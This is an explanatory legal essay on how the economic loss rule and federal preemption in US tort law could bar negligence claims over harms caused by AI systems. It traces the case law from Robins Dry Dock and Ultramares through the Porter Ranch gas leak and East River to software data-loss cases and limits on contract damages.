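# How Preemption and the Economic Loss Doctrine Could Block Tort Remedies for AI Harms

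## Negligence claims, kinds of loss, and the two legal bars

Two doctrines of United States law, the economic loss rule and federal preemption, can defeat a lawsuit over harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, no matter how careless the company behind it was. The economic loss rule restricts negligence claims for purely financial loss. Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. Both doctrines matter for AI because people harmed by AI systems mostly have to rely on state tort law, especially negligence.

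A tort is an act or omission that causes a legally recognized harm for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), tort law is largely state law, and many of its basic principles are common law, which judges make case by case. Because each state's courts develop their own common law, the same facts can support a claim in one state but not in another.

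To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove duty, breach, causation and damage. For example, a driver looks at a phone instead of the road and hits a pedestrian. The driver owed the pedestrian a duty to take reasonable care and breached it by looking away. The breach caused the injury because the collision would not have happened otherwise, and because an injury of that sort was foreseeable, which lawyers call proximate cause. The pedestrian's injury is also a kind of damage that courts compensate.

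A negligence claim requires a legal duty as well as carelessness. A court can find that a defendant was careless and caused the plaintiff serious harm, and still reject the claim because the defendant had no duty to protect this plaintiff from this kind of harm.

### How a suit can end before the evidence

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what happened. The defendant can then file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff would have no claim even if every alleged fact were true. Federal courts hear such motions under Rule 12(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and California's state courts call their version a demurrer. The defendant can file this motion before discovery, the stage when the two sides exchange evidence by handing over documents and answering questions under oath.

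The judge takes the alleged facts as true and decides only whether they amount to a valid claim. The US Supreme Court limited this rule for federal courts in its 2009 decision *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (FindLaw, 2024). A judge need not accept bare legal conclusions, such as "the defendant was negligent", and the alleged facts must make the claim plausible, not merely possible. A plaintiff whose complaint falls short gets no discovery.

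Courts usually apply both the economic loss rule and preemption early in a case, because both depend mainly on questions of law. The economic loss rule concerns whether the defendant owed a duty of care, which the judge decides. Open Casebook's *Emotional and Economic Harm*, a chapter of an online torts textbook, describes duty as an "on/off gate" that courts try to open or shut early in a case. Whether federal law displaces a claim depends largely on how a judge reads a federal statute or regulation, though a defendant can also raise preemption later.

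The timing hurts some plaintiffs more than others. When an AI model misbehaves, the best evidence of carelessness (test results, internal warnings, decisions to release anyway) is in the files of the developer, the company that trained and released the model. A plaintiff who loses a motion to dismiss never sees those files.

Amending the complaint also does little to overcome either bar. After *Iqbal*, some commentators feared that judges would dismiss claims that discovery would have vindicated. *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal* (Cecil, Cort and colleagues, 2011) compared rulings from 2006 and 2010 in 23 federal district courts and found no general rise in dismissals that denied the plaintiff a chance to amend. But while amendment can fix a complaint that lacks facts, it cannot give a plaintiff who lost only money a physical injury to allege, or remove a federal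 statute that preempts the claim.

### Sorting the losses from one accident

Suppose a developer supplies control software to a factory, and a fault in the software makes a machine overheat and catch fire. The fire burns a worker and ruins the machine, which the factory owns. Production stops for a month. The sandwich shop next door, which sells mostly to the factory's workers, loses most of its customers. The worker, the factory and the shop all sue the developer for negligence.

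| Loss | Who suffers it | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Burns | Worker | Physical (bodily injury) |
| Wages missed during recovery | Worker | Consequential economic loss |
| Ruined machine | Factory | Physical (property damage) |
| Profit missed while production stops | Factory | Consequential economic loss |
| Sales missed for lack of customers | Shop | Pure economic loss |

Consequential economic loss is financial loss that results from an injury to the plaintiff's own body or property, and it is normally recoverable. For example, Open Casebook explains that someone who negligently breaks another person's foot owes that person lost wages as well as the doctor's bills. Pure economic loss does not result from such an injury. Farnsworth (2016), in *The Economic Loss Rule*, describes it as "a loss of money and nothing else" and gives a vanished investment, a decline in business and a lost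 inheritance as typical examples. Farnsworth was the Reporter, or lead drafter, for the volume on economic harm in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the common law from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

The factory and the shop both lost income because the same machine caught fire, but only the factory owned the machine. Small changes to the facts can therefore move a loss from one row of the table to another. If the machine had belonged to a supplier and made parts the factory had a contract to buy, the factory's lost profit would result from damage to someone else's property, and most courts would class it with the shop's. If the software had frozen without damaging anything, the income the factory lost during its idle month would be pure economic loss. If the factory had bought the machine and software together as one product, many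 courts would treat even the ruined machine as an economic loss, because the product damaged only itself.

Employees can be in the same position as the shop. In 1975, a California appeals court held that workers could not sue a railroad for wages they lost after an explosion, allegedly the railroad's fault, destroyed the factory that employed them. The explosion had not injured the workers or damaged their property.

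The size of the loss does not affect its classification. A scorched sleeve is property damage, while a shop's bankruptcy, on these facts, is pure economic loss. Farnsworth calls the idea that money is a lesser thing for the law to protect "mostly nonsense" and points to the victims of Bernard Madoff, whose fraudulent fund wiped out its investors.

Businesses in a real case were in much the same position as the shop. In October 2015 a natural gas storage site near Porter Ranch, a Los Angeles suburb of about 30,000 people, began to leak. The Southern California Gas Company took four months to get the leak under control. About 100,000 tons of gas escaped, and about 15,000 people temporarily moved out. A local taekwondo school's enrollment collapsed, a contractor's trade fell by a quarter, and restaurants, pharmacies and a day care lost business too. The businesses sued the gas company for negligence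 without alleging any personal injury or property damage.

The trial judge let the businesses' case proceed, reasoning that companies that do not pay the full cost of their accidents will spend too little on preventing them. An appeals court reversed. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, Justice Cuéllar (2019), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, assumed the businesses' allegations were true, including negligence, and still ruled against them at the complaint stage. The gas company had a duty to guard against injuring people and damaging property, but not against purely economic losses of this sort.

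### The two bars

In its broad form, the economic loss rule bars recovery in negligence for most pure economic loss. Chief Justice Hecht (2014), writing for the Texas Supreme Court, described it as a long-standing common-law restriction on recovering purely economic damages "unaccompanied by injury to the plaintiff or his property". Courts give different reasons for the rule, chiefly the fear of limitless liability and a preference for letting people allocate financial risk by contract. They also recognize exceptions. The main one in California applies when the plaintiff and defendant have a "special relationship", as when a notary botches a will and the intended heir loses the inheritance.

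States disagree about how far the economic loss rule reaches, and some use the name for a narrower rule about contracts or defective products. This is partly because the name is recent. Farnsworth counted fewer than thirty American cases that used it before 1985 and more than 5,000 in the three decades after.

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Where Congress has displaced state law, expressly or by implication, a claim under that state law fails. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) note in *Federal Preemption* that this includes common-law claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), for example, the US Supreme Court held that federal car-safety regulation displaced a state tort suit by a driver who was hurt in a crash and complained that the car had no driver's airbag.

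So the kind of loss, which matters a great deal under the economic loss rule, may not matter at all under preemption. In the factory story, the economic loss rule as California applies it would bar the shop's claim but not the claims for the worker's burns and the factory's machine. A federal statute displacing all state tort claims over industrial software would bar every claim in the table. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can displace state tort law entirely or leave parts of it intact, so much depends on the statute's wording.

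The two bars also differ in who can remove them. The economic loss rule is a limit that state courts place on their own tort law, so a state's highest court can relax it, and the state legislature can override it by giving victims a statutory right to sue. Only a change in federal law can undo preemption. Even if a state legislature created a right to recover financial losses from AI developers, a later act of Congress could displace that right along with the state's common law.

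### Why the question matters for AI

The United States has no general federal statute on AI liability. Some states have passed narrow ones, such as California's 2025 law giving people a right to sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Where no such statute applies, the common law does. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, tort liability "always exists in the background" unless some law provides otherwise, and no law shields software in general.

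Negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Products liability, which can make the seller of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness, might also apply, but no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Negligence suits over AI face obstacles besides preemption and the economic loss doctrine. For example, plaintiffs must prove that the model caused the harm and, in federal court, that they have standing (a concrete injury to themselves). Defendants can also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech.

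The best-known AI suits so far are about deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Her suit survived a motion to dismiss, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) recounts, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The economic loss rule does not bar a claim over a death, but preemption could.

But much of the harm AI systems can do to people is financial. A model can defraud a customer, take a business offline, make ruinous trades or help a thief copy a database without injuring anyone or damaging anything physical. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving developers some protection from tort suits in exchange for outside oversight, but it still lists loss of personal or digital property through fraud and cyberattacks among the gravest dangers, alongside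 physical harm.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and cheats a consumer because its developer built or tested it carelessly. If a human salesperson had told the same lies, the consumer could sue the salesperson for deceit, an intentional tort that protects against financial loss. The consumer cannot sue the software, and would have to sue the developer for negligence. On the orthodox view of negligence, the developer owed the consumer no duty of care to prevent financial loss.

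## The rule against recovering financial loss from a stranger

American courts often trace that orthodox view to *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint*, a maritime case that the US Supreme Court decided in 1927. The plaintiffs had chartered the steamship *Bjornefjord*. The ship had to go into dry dock at least once every six months, and the charterers paid no rent until it was ready again. In August 1917 the dry dock company carelessly damaged the propeller and had to replace it, so the charterers lost the use of the ship for two weeks. The company settled with the ship's owners. The charterers sued the company for their own loss and won in two lower courts.

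Justice Holmes reversed, finding no basis for the charterers to recover. The company had made its docking contract with the owners, and not for the charterers' benefit. The charterers had no property right in the ship, which the owners still possessed. They had only a contract with the owners, and Holmes wrote that someone who wrongfully damages one person's property does not have to pay a second person just because that person had a contract with the first. The appeals court had thought that the owners might have recovered the whole value of the lost use and passed on a share. Holmes answered that the company owed the charterers' share to no one, because no one had a claim to it.

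Later courts made the rule broader than the one Holmes wrote. He stated it as a general rule about contracts "unknown to the doer of the wrong", and the dry dock company learned of the charter only after the delay had begun. In *People Exp. Airlines, Inc. v. Consolidated Rail*, Handler (1985) noted for the New Jersey Supreme Court that neither *Robins* nor an 1875 English precedent had absolutely barred such claims, although a nearly absolute bar grew out of them. *Robins* did not bind state courts on their own tort law, but most of them followed it. Federal courts still follow it in maritime cases. In 2013 one appeals court applied maritime law to reject claims for money lost because a drawbridge malfunctioned.

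### From one charterer to an indeterminate class

*Robins* involved one group of charterers and one ship. Four years later, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, considered a mistake that could have cost any number of people money. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) described an audit of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co. The accountants certified that the firm was worth about $1.07 million when it was in fact insolvent. An employee had added some $707,000 of fictitious sales to the ledger, and a jury could find that the accountants never checked the entry against the invoices. They gave Stern 32 numbered copies of the certified balance sheet, knowing that he would show them to lenders. Ultramares, a finance company that no one had mentioned to the accountants in connection with the audit, lent money in reliance on one copy. Stern's firm went bankrupt in January 1925.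 A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for negligence.

Cardozo accepted that the audit was careless but rejected the negligence verdict. If a "thoughtless slip or blunder" were enough for liability, he wrote, accountants would face "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He expected the same liability to extend to lawyers who certify bonds and companies that insure land titles. He also saw that such a broad duty would make proving fraud nearly pointless, since proving negligence would be enough. But he ordered a new trial on the fraud claim, because the accountants had certified as fact something they might not have checked at all. The economic loss rule still limits negligence claims but not fraud claims.

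Seventy years later the same court applied Cardozo's worry to a physical accident. In December 1997, part of the south wall of a 39-story tower at 540 Madison Avenue collapsed after construction work aggravated existing defects, according to Schlam Stone's *Who Pays When a New York Office to Residential Conversion Goes Wrong* (2026). The collapse closed more than a dozen blocks of midtown Manhattan for weeks. A neighboring delicatessen and other shops sued the owner for lost income on behalf of every business in the closed area. An intermediate court let the claims proceed, but the Court of Appeals reversed in *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001).

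The judges agreed that a landowner must take precautions against injuring people on adjoining premises, but they refused to find a duty "to protect an entire urban neighborhood against purely economic losses". They saw no satisfactory way to draw a geographic line between people with only financial losses, so they limited the duty to people who had suffered personal injury or property damage. They admitted that this limit was "to an extent arbitrary" because it excludes people whose losses the owner could foresee. The ruling is still New York law. The New York Appellate Division used it in *Roundabout Theatre Co. v Tishman* (2003) to dismiss a theater's claim after a construction elevator tower collapsed and the city closed the streets. Schlam Stone's lawyers applied it in August 2026 to neighbors evacuated after another structural failure.

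In the California gas leak litigation, the businesses of Porter Ranch could rely on a provision of California's Civil Code that makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. The provision does not distinguish financial loss from bodily injury. Cuéllar held that courts presume a duty of care under it only for traditional kinds of harm, such as bodily injury, and that a plaintiff claiming pure economic loss has to establish the duty.

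Cuéllar also could not find a workable boundary for the claims. The businesses had proposed a radius of five miles, but he saw no reason to pay a shop 4.9 miles from the leak and refuse one 5.1 miles away, or to refuse a firm ten miles away that depended on supplying Porter Ranch. The evacuation zone had grown during the leak, and using it as the boundary would give a careless company a motive to lobby for a small evacuation or withhold information from officials. Setting a time limit was just as hard, because the businesses claimed that trade would never fully recover while the gas site stayed in use. Paying only businesses that closed would reward a restaurant for closing when it could have served a few customers.

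Cuéllar called the result "the least-worst rule out there". He expressly took no position on whether the same difficulties arise in cyberspace.

### The Restatement's position

The Restatement (Third) of Torts volume on economic harm supports these results. Members of the American Law Institute (2018) approved its last part in May 2018, but the Institute didn't publish the volume until 2020, so the California court worked from drafts. Section 1, as the court quoted it, recognizes "no general duty to avoid the unintentional infliction of economic loss on another". Later sections set out the duties that do exist, including professionals' duties to their clients (section 4) and duties concerning negligent misrepresentation (section 5), negligent services (section 6) and public nuisance (section 8). Section 7 denies recovery for financial loss that results from injury to someone else's person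 or property, and its commentary uses the Madison Avenue collapse as an illustration. The Institute uses the name "economic loss rule" only for section 3, which covers parties who have a contract with each other.

A Restatement binds no court, and its lead drafter, Farnsworth, reads section 1 less strictly than some judges do. He wrote in 2016 that the drafters intended no presumption against liability. In his account, a duty to avoid causing economic loss needs a specific justification, but a judge should approach a truly new kind of case from "an initial position of agnosticism". Cuéllar, quoting an earlier California decision, called recovery "the exception, not the rule". The two views lead to the same result for a collapsed wall or a blocked bridge, but they could lead to different results for a kind of harm that no court has considered. A plaintiff who faces a presumption against liability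 can lose because the case doesn't fit an existing exception.

### How well the reasons hold up

Judges most often justify the rule by citing the fear of indeterminate liability. Physical damage is usually limited, but financial loss spreads from each victim to those who trade with that victim. In a 1985 case about an oil spill, Judge Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, listed the parties a spill foreseeably harms: blockaded ships, marina merchants, the merchants' suppliers, the employees of both, and the suppliers' own suppliers.

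Handler answered first that physical harm can also spread widely ("A single overturned lantern may burn Chicago"), and courts limit liability for it with the ordinary requirement of proximate cause. Second, a fear of too many claims justifies limiting liability but not denying recovery to everyone. He wrote that under the existing rule, a plaintiff with slight property damage can recover large financial losses that a neighbor without such damage cannot.

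The fear of liability to an indeterminate class is weakest when the defendant could have counted the victims in advance. It hardly explains *Robins*, where only the charterers stood to lose the use of the ship, and it explains a June 2026 New York appeals ruling even less. In *1992 Third Realty LLC v Third Ave NY Realty LLC*, Moulton (2026) considered a claim by a developer whose excavation the city had stopped after the building next door shifted. The developer blamed the building's poor condition and claimed at least $16 million for the delay. Moulton's first ground for dismissal was that an owner has no duty to keep a building strong enough to protect a neighbor's digging. He added that purely financial losses would fall outside any such duty. He acknowledged that a single developer is not an indeterminate class, but applied the *532 Madison* limit anyway to spare landowners "insurer-like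 liability".

The remaining argument in such a case is that the law needs a clear line somewhere. In *Louisiana ex rel. Guste v. M/V Testbank* (1985), a Gulf Coast shipping case, a federal appeals court objected that critics of the physical-damage requirement had no rule to put in its place. California's courts once judged bystanders' claims for emotional distress case by case, got inconsistent results, and went back to a fixed rule. That history favors certainty, but it would support other fixed lines equally well.

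A second reason is that the victims can protect themselves. *Testbank* arose from a ship collision that spilled twelve tons of a toxic chemical and halted fishing across 400 square miles. The court rejected claims from boat-rental firms, seafood restaurants and bait shops. The judges reasoned that an insurer cannot easily price a shipowner's liability to everyone who might lose money, but a bait shop knows roughly what it earns and can insure those earnings. Some victims can also protect themselves by contract. The *Bjornefjord*'s charterers could have bargained with the owners for compensation if the ship came back late from the dock.

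This works much better for charterers than for a taekwondo school, which has no dealings with the nearby gas company. Farnsworth claims only that ripple victims can "often (though not always)" protect themselves. Cuéllar conceded that many existing business-interruption policies might not cover the Porter Ranch losses, and suggested only that insurers might now see a market for such coverage. Workers who lose wages when someone else's accident closes their factory are probably in the worst position.

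Relying on victims' insurance also means that the careless party doesn't pay for their losses, which was the trial judge's objection in the gas leak case. Cuéllar replied that the gas company was still paying for the leak. By its own account it had spent about $450 million on remedial measures and agreed to pay local authorities another $120 million, and some 50,000 people had claimed property damage in other suits. The company faced these costs because the leak made people ill and coated neighborhoods in an oily mist. Carelessness that causes no physical harm may not lead to such costs, and the argument that liability is needed for deterrence is then stronger than it was in Porter Ranch.

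Economists have offered a third reason for the rule, that one firm's loss is often another's gain. Suppose a truck destroys a bridge and a restaurant beyond it loses $10,000 in profit, while restaurants on the near side gain $9,000 from the same diners. Society loses $1,000 from the switch, plus the diners' disappointment at eating at their second choice. If the trucker had to pay the first restaurant $10,000, he would pay far more than society lost from the switch.

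Farnsworth reports this argument but gives it little weight, because courts have not relied on it when they deny recovery. Tort law is also concerned with unjust transfers such as theft, which by this argument costs society very little, since the thief has what the victim lost. And some financial losses are not offset by anyone else's gain, such as the wages a firm pays to staff who have no work because of an evacuation.

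### When a stranger can recover

*J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory*, a California Supreme Court decision of 1979, is the standard example of a special relationship. A property owner hired a contractor to renovate space that a restaurant operator rented. The contractor finished late and the restaurant lost income. The restaurant had no contract with the contractor, but the court let it sue for negligence. It weighed six factors:

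1. how far the transaction was intended to affect the plaintiff;
2. how foreseeable the harm was;
3. how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury;
4. how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to the injury;
5. how much moral blame attaches to the conduct;
6. whether liability would help prevent future harm.

If courts used these factors as a checklist, many plaintiffs would benefit. The Porter Ranch businesses could have made a fair case on every factor except the first, but later decisions have made that factor close to decisive. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court rejected most claims by investors against an auditor, although it agreed that their losses were "certainly" foreseeable. The court said to consider all the relevant policies together and not to tally factors. Cuéllar later defined a special relationship as one in which the plaintiff was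 an intended beneficiary of a particular transaction and the defendant carried it out negligently. The restaurant fits that definition, but the Porter Ranch businesses conceded that their only tie to the gas company was their location.

Invited reliance covers careless statements. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy. The weighers got the weight wrong, the buyer overpaid, and Cardozo's court held the weighers liable to the buyer. In *Ultramares*, Cardozo explained why the auditors were different. Informing the buyer was the "end and aim of the transaction" in *Glanzer*, whereas the auditors' certificate was mainly for Stern's own use, to show to others as Stern saw fit. He also cited a case in which a company that supplied ticker prices to brokers was not liable to a broker's customer for a careless report.

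In Farnsworth's statement of the modern version, someone who acts for the purpose of giving the plaintiff a basis for reliance is liable if the plaintiff reasonably relies. So if a company commissions an audit to persuade a particular investor to buy its shares, a careless auditor is liable to that investor. A consultant who wrongly tells a town that a builder's work is substandard is not liable to the builder who has to redo it, because the report was for the town.

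A public nuisance is an interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of streets or clean water. Officials normally deal with it, and a private plaintiff can sue only for a special injury, different from the community's. Commercial fishermen are the usual example. In *Union Oil v. Oppen* (1974), a federal appeals court applying both maritime and California law let them recover for the loss of fish after an oil spill, but said its ruling did not extend to others whose business the spill had disturbed. Handler took cases like this as evidence that courts will protect anyone whose living depends directly on a public resource. Cuéllar attributed *Union Oil* to maritime law's traditional favor toward seamen, which makes it much less useful to people on land. Florida's Supreme Court also allowed fishermen's claims in 2010, so the exception is not confined to federal courts.

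Claims involving city streets have been less successful. In *Goldberg Weprin and Ustin L.L.P. v Tishman Construction Corp*, a New York appeals court rejected a nuisance claim over the elevator-tower collapse because the injury was "common to the entire community". It distinguished the Madison Avenue shopkeepers, whose losses it considered substantial enough to support a claim. In 2001, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reversed the shopkeepers' victories.

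Only New Jersey has clearly rejected the majority rule for accidents of this kind. On July 22, 1981, ethylene oxide escaped from a punctured rail tank car at Port Newark and caught fire. The authorities evacuated everyone within a mile, including the staff of People Express, an airline based in a terminal at Newark's airport. The terminal stayed shut for twelve hours. Nothing exploded and its property was undamaged, but the airline canceled flights and had nobody to take bookings by telephone.

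Handler's court unanimously let the airline go to trial. It held that a defendant must take reasonable care not to cause economic loss to particular plaintiffs, or an "identifiable class" of plaintiffs, if it knows or has reason to know that its conduct is likely to harm them. The defendant must be able to foresee what sort of people are in the class, roughly how many there are, how predictable their presence is and what kind of loss they will suffer, not just that somebody will lose money. Drivers who happen to be stuck on a nearby highway would not qualify, but the airline did because it was next to the rail yard, its business was obvious, the defendants had reason to know how volatile the chemical was, and some of them had apparently drawn up an emergency plan to evacuate the area.

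Other courts have mostly declined to follow *People Express*. New York's Court of Appeals rejected it in *532 Madison*, as did the District of Columbia's highest court in 2014, and Cuéllar adopted one scholar's description of it as "a lonely outpost". His main objection was that such a test leads to a separate dispute over the facts of every accident. But he did not show that the New Jersey test would have let every Porter Ranch business recover. People Express was locked out of its offices for twelve hours, whereas the named Porter Ranch plaintiffs mainly complained that customers had moved away indefinitely.

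### How a judge would decide a stranger's claim

When a plaintiff sues a defendant for negligence over lost money and the two have no contract, a judge could analyze the claim in this order.

1. **Does a statute allow the claim?** California lets people who earn at least a quarter of their income from activities that use natural resources recover lost profits after an oil spill, without proving fault. Congress has passed a similar law.
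2. **Is the claim really for negligence?** The economic loss rule does not block claims for fraud or for intentionally interfering with a contract.
3. **Did the loss result from injury to the plaintiff's own body or property?** If so, ordinary negligence law applies. The edges vary. Moulton, for instance, distinguished an earlier New York case in which excavation tilted a building and destroyed a tenant's business, on the ground that the tenant's losses were tied to damage to the building it leased.
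4. **Does a recognized duty cover the plaintiff?** This is where a special relationship, invited reliance or a special injury from a public nuisance comes in. In California the plaintiff generally has to be an intended beneficiary of the transaction. For careless statements, *Ultramares* asked for a bond close to that of a contract.
5. **Is the case in New Jersey?** There the judge also asks whether the plaintiff belongs to an identifiable class that the defendant had particular reason to foresee.
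6. **If nothing so far helps the plaintiff, is there any reason to recognize a new duty?** Most judges would dismiss at this point. Sharkey (2017), in *Can Data Breach Claims Survive the Economic Loss Rule?*, described Massachusetts and Pennsylvania as applying the rule with particular rigor, though Pennsylvania's highest court relaxed its version in a 2018 data-breach case. California judges still weigh the relevant policies as a whole. A judge who took Farnsworth's advice would begin without a presumption, and ask whether the claim threatens indeterminate liability and whether the plaintiff could have covered the risk by contract.

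## The rule between contracting parties and for defective products

The Porter Ranch businesses had no contract with the gas company. A business that buys software usually has one with the seller, and courts apply a different limit to its claims, also called the "economic loss rule." If a product fails or damages only itself, most states reject a tort claim and leave the buyer to contract law. The buyer's rights then depend on what the seller promised and on the contract's other terms, which the seller usually wrote.

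### A truck and four supertankers

The product version of the rule comes largely from *Seely v. White Motor*, a 1965 California case. Seely bought a truck for his hauling business, and it bounced so violently that he could not use it normally. The dealer tried for eleven months to fix it. Seely stopped paying, lost the truck, and sued the manufacturer, White Motor. The California Supreme Court upheld an award of about $11,700 for the payments he had made and $9,200 for lost profits, because White Motor had warranted in writing that the truck was free from defects.

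The court would not base that award on strict liability in tort, which requires no proof of carelessness. It reasoned that legislatures had written sales law to govern the economic relations between suppliers and consumers, and that courts had developed strict liability for the separate problem of physical injury. A manufacturer is therefore liable for a defective truck that injures its driver, regardless of the contract terms, but is liable for a truck that performs poorly only if it promised better performance.

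The US Supreme Court adopted a similar approach for maritime cases in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc* (Blackmun, 1986), which concerned four supertankers with faulty turbines. On one ship a steam ring had virtually disintegrated, and on another the installers had put a valve in backwards. The companies that chartered the ships sued the turbine maker in tort for more than $8 million in repairs and lost income. They had also brought warranty claims, but dropped them after the maker objected that the claims were too late. The court unanimously held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty, in negligence or strict liability, to prevent a product from damaging itself.

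Blackmun gave several reasons. Safety matters less when a defect damages only the product itself, and a commercial buyer can insure against that loss. A buyer who accepts a limited warranty pays a lower price, and one with a full warranty can recover lost profits as well as repair costs. Contract claims are mostly limited to the parties to the contract, but a tort duty might extend to companies that subchartered the ships, then to their customers, and so on. If product liability grew too far, he wrote, "contract law would drown in a sea of tort".

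Some states had allowed tort claims even when a defect harmed only the product itself. New Jersey had let the buyer of marred carpeting sue the manufacturer, though by 1986 its courts had abandoned that position for commercial buyers. Alaska allowed such claims when the defect had endangered people or other property. That test might have helped the charterers of the *Stuyvesant*, because the ship lost normal power in a severe storm in the Gulf of Alaska. Blackmun thought tests based on the degree of danger were too uncertain for manufacturers to plan around.

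His argument from bargaining is strong for the tanker charterers, whose agreements specified who would pay for repairs. He relied on commercial parties usually having similar bargaining power. That is much less true when a small firm accepts a software company's standard terms online.

### What counts as other property

A buyer can still sue in tort when a defective product damages something else the buyer owns, but it can be hard to tell what counts as part of the product. Delaval had supplied each turbine as one package, so Blackmun treated it as a single unit rather than as a set of parts in which a defective one had damaged the others. He reasoned that otherwise almost any machine failure would count as property damage, because nearly all machines have parts.

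The Supreme Court returned to the question in *Saratoga Fishing Company v. J. M. Martinac & Company* (Breyer, 1997), where a fishing boat with a defective hydraulic system caught fire and sank. The boat's first owner had added a skiff, a net and spare parts before selling it. The Court held that the added equipment was "other property", so the second owner could recover for it in tort, but not for the boat itself.

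Software is harder to separate from its surroundings. A customer might run a vendor's program on another company's computer, use the program to store years of records, and receive weekly code updates. A judge has to decide which of these make up the product, and whether a computer is damaged at all if it will not start but its hardware is intact.

Early decisions mostly favored the sellers. In *Transport Corporation of America v. IBM* (1994), a disk drive failed and a trucking company's computer system was down for about 34 hours. The company claimed roughly $473,000 in lost business and argued that the data on the drive was other property. A federal appeals court applying Minnesota law disagreed, treating the drive and its data as part of one computer system and noting that the parties had contemplated a drive failure. A year later, in *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics*, the same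 court applied Missouri law and classed the data a pharmacy lost when its computer system failed as a commercial loss from a product that had not performed.

The trucking decision gave two reasons, and they lead to different results when the vendor did not sell the computer. If the test is whether the product and the damaged thing form one system, a program that wipes files on a customer's existing machine may well have damaged other property. If the test is whether the parties could foresee the damage when they signed, the exception nearly disappears, because anyone who buys software can foresee that it might lose data. Michigan's highest court applied the second test broadly in *Neibarger v. Universal Cooperatives* (1992), where dairy farmers said that a faulty milking system had made their cows sick. Although the cows were not part of the milking system, the court confined the farmers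 to sales law because buyers and sellers of such equipment could anticipate harm to the herd.

Outside negligence law, courts disagree about whether data is property that someone can damage. In 2000, a federal judge in Arizona held that a distributor's computers had suffered "physical damage" under its insurance policy when a power cut erased their programming. In 2003, a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property, so America Online's insurer did not have to defend it against customers who said its software had disrupted their computers. New York's highest court ruled in 2007 that a person can sue for conversion, the wrongful taking of property, over electronic records. These decisions concern insurance policies or a different tort, so a plaintiff with corrupted files can cite them only by analogy.

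Bad output is a weaker basis for a tort claim than lost data. In *Hou-Tex v. Landmark Graphics* (2000), an oil company drilled a dry hole because a bug in seismic software had put the well in the wrong place. A Texas appeals court rejected its negligence claim against the software maker under the economic loss rule, even though the oil company's contractor, not the oil company, had licensed the program. The software had damaged nothing, and the oil company had lost only the money it spent on the well.

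### Duties that exist apart from the contract

The rule between contracting parties also covers services, where there may be no defective product. A plumber who never turns up has broken a contract, but one who floods the kitchen has also breached a duty not to damage other people's property, which exists even without a contract. Courts call this an independent duty, and a customer who wants to sue in tort for a badly performed contract generally has to identify one.

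California's Supreme Court read the requirement strictly in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022). A homeowner had fallen behind on his loans and asked the bank to modify them. He said that the bank handled his applications carelessly and led him to think his house was safe from foreclosure. He then lost the house. The court held that the bank owed him no tort duty to process the applications carefully, because his claim arose from the loan contracts and was not independent of them. It also refused to apply the factors from *J'Aire*, the restaurant case, because those are for plaintiffs who have no contract with the defendant.

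Two years later, in *Rattagan v. Uber*, the same court left more room for fraud claims. Rattagan, an Argentine lawyer who represented Uber's foreign subsidiaries, alleged that Uber hid its plans to launch in Buenos Aires and that the launch exposed him to a police raid and criminal charges. The court held that a party to a contract can sue for fraudulent concealment if the plaintiff can prove the tort independently of the contract's rights and obligations, and if the harm goes beyond the risks the parties reasonably contemplated when they signed.

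In *Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013), Florida's Supreme Court limited the economic loss rule to product liability cases. A condominium association had spent heavily on repairs after two hurricanes, relying on its insurance broker's advice about how much its policy would pay. The insurer disputed the amount, and the association sued the broker. The court held that the rule could not block the suit. The decision may help plaintiffs less than it first appears to, because, as a concurring justice pointed out, ordinary contract principles still require a tort that is independent of the breach. Some judges have since dismissed claims in Florida on that ground.

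### Liability caps and the ways around them

Software contracts commonly include two clauses that restrict what a customer can recover. One excludes consequential damages, which are losses that follow from a breach, such as profits lost while a system is down. The other caps any remaining damages, often at the fees the customer paid over a year or two. Suppose a program that costs $100,000 a year fails and shuts down a factory, causing $5 million in losses. The economic loss rule confines the factory's owner to a contract claim, and the contract might limit that claim to $100,000.

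Plaintiffs can escape a contract's limit on damages only if the law refuses to enforce it. The leading recent decision is *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.* (Liu, 2025). New England Country Foods sold barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's and hired VanLaw to manufacture it. It sought $6 million, alleging that VanLaw secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it to Trader Joe's directly. A federal judge dismissed the case because the contract excluded lost profits. Liu wrote for the California Supreme Court that state law voids limits on damages for willful injury to a person or property, as well as complete releases from liability for it.

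The protection the clause gives therefore depends on the degree of fault. In California, according to Liu, parties cannot release each other from liability for willful injury or gross negligence (conduct that falls short of even a minimal standard of care). They can release liability for ordinary negligence unless the release affects the public interest. Liu also held that parties can limit liability for a "pure" breach of contract, even a deliberate one, so a vendor can rely on its cap if it knowingly breaks a promise, but not if it commits a separate willful tort.

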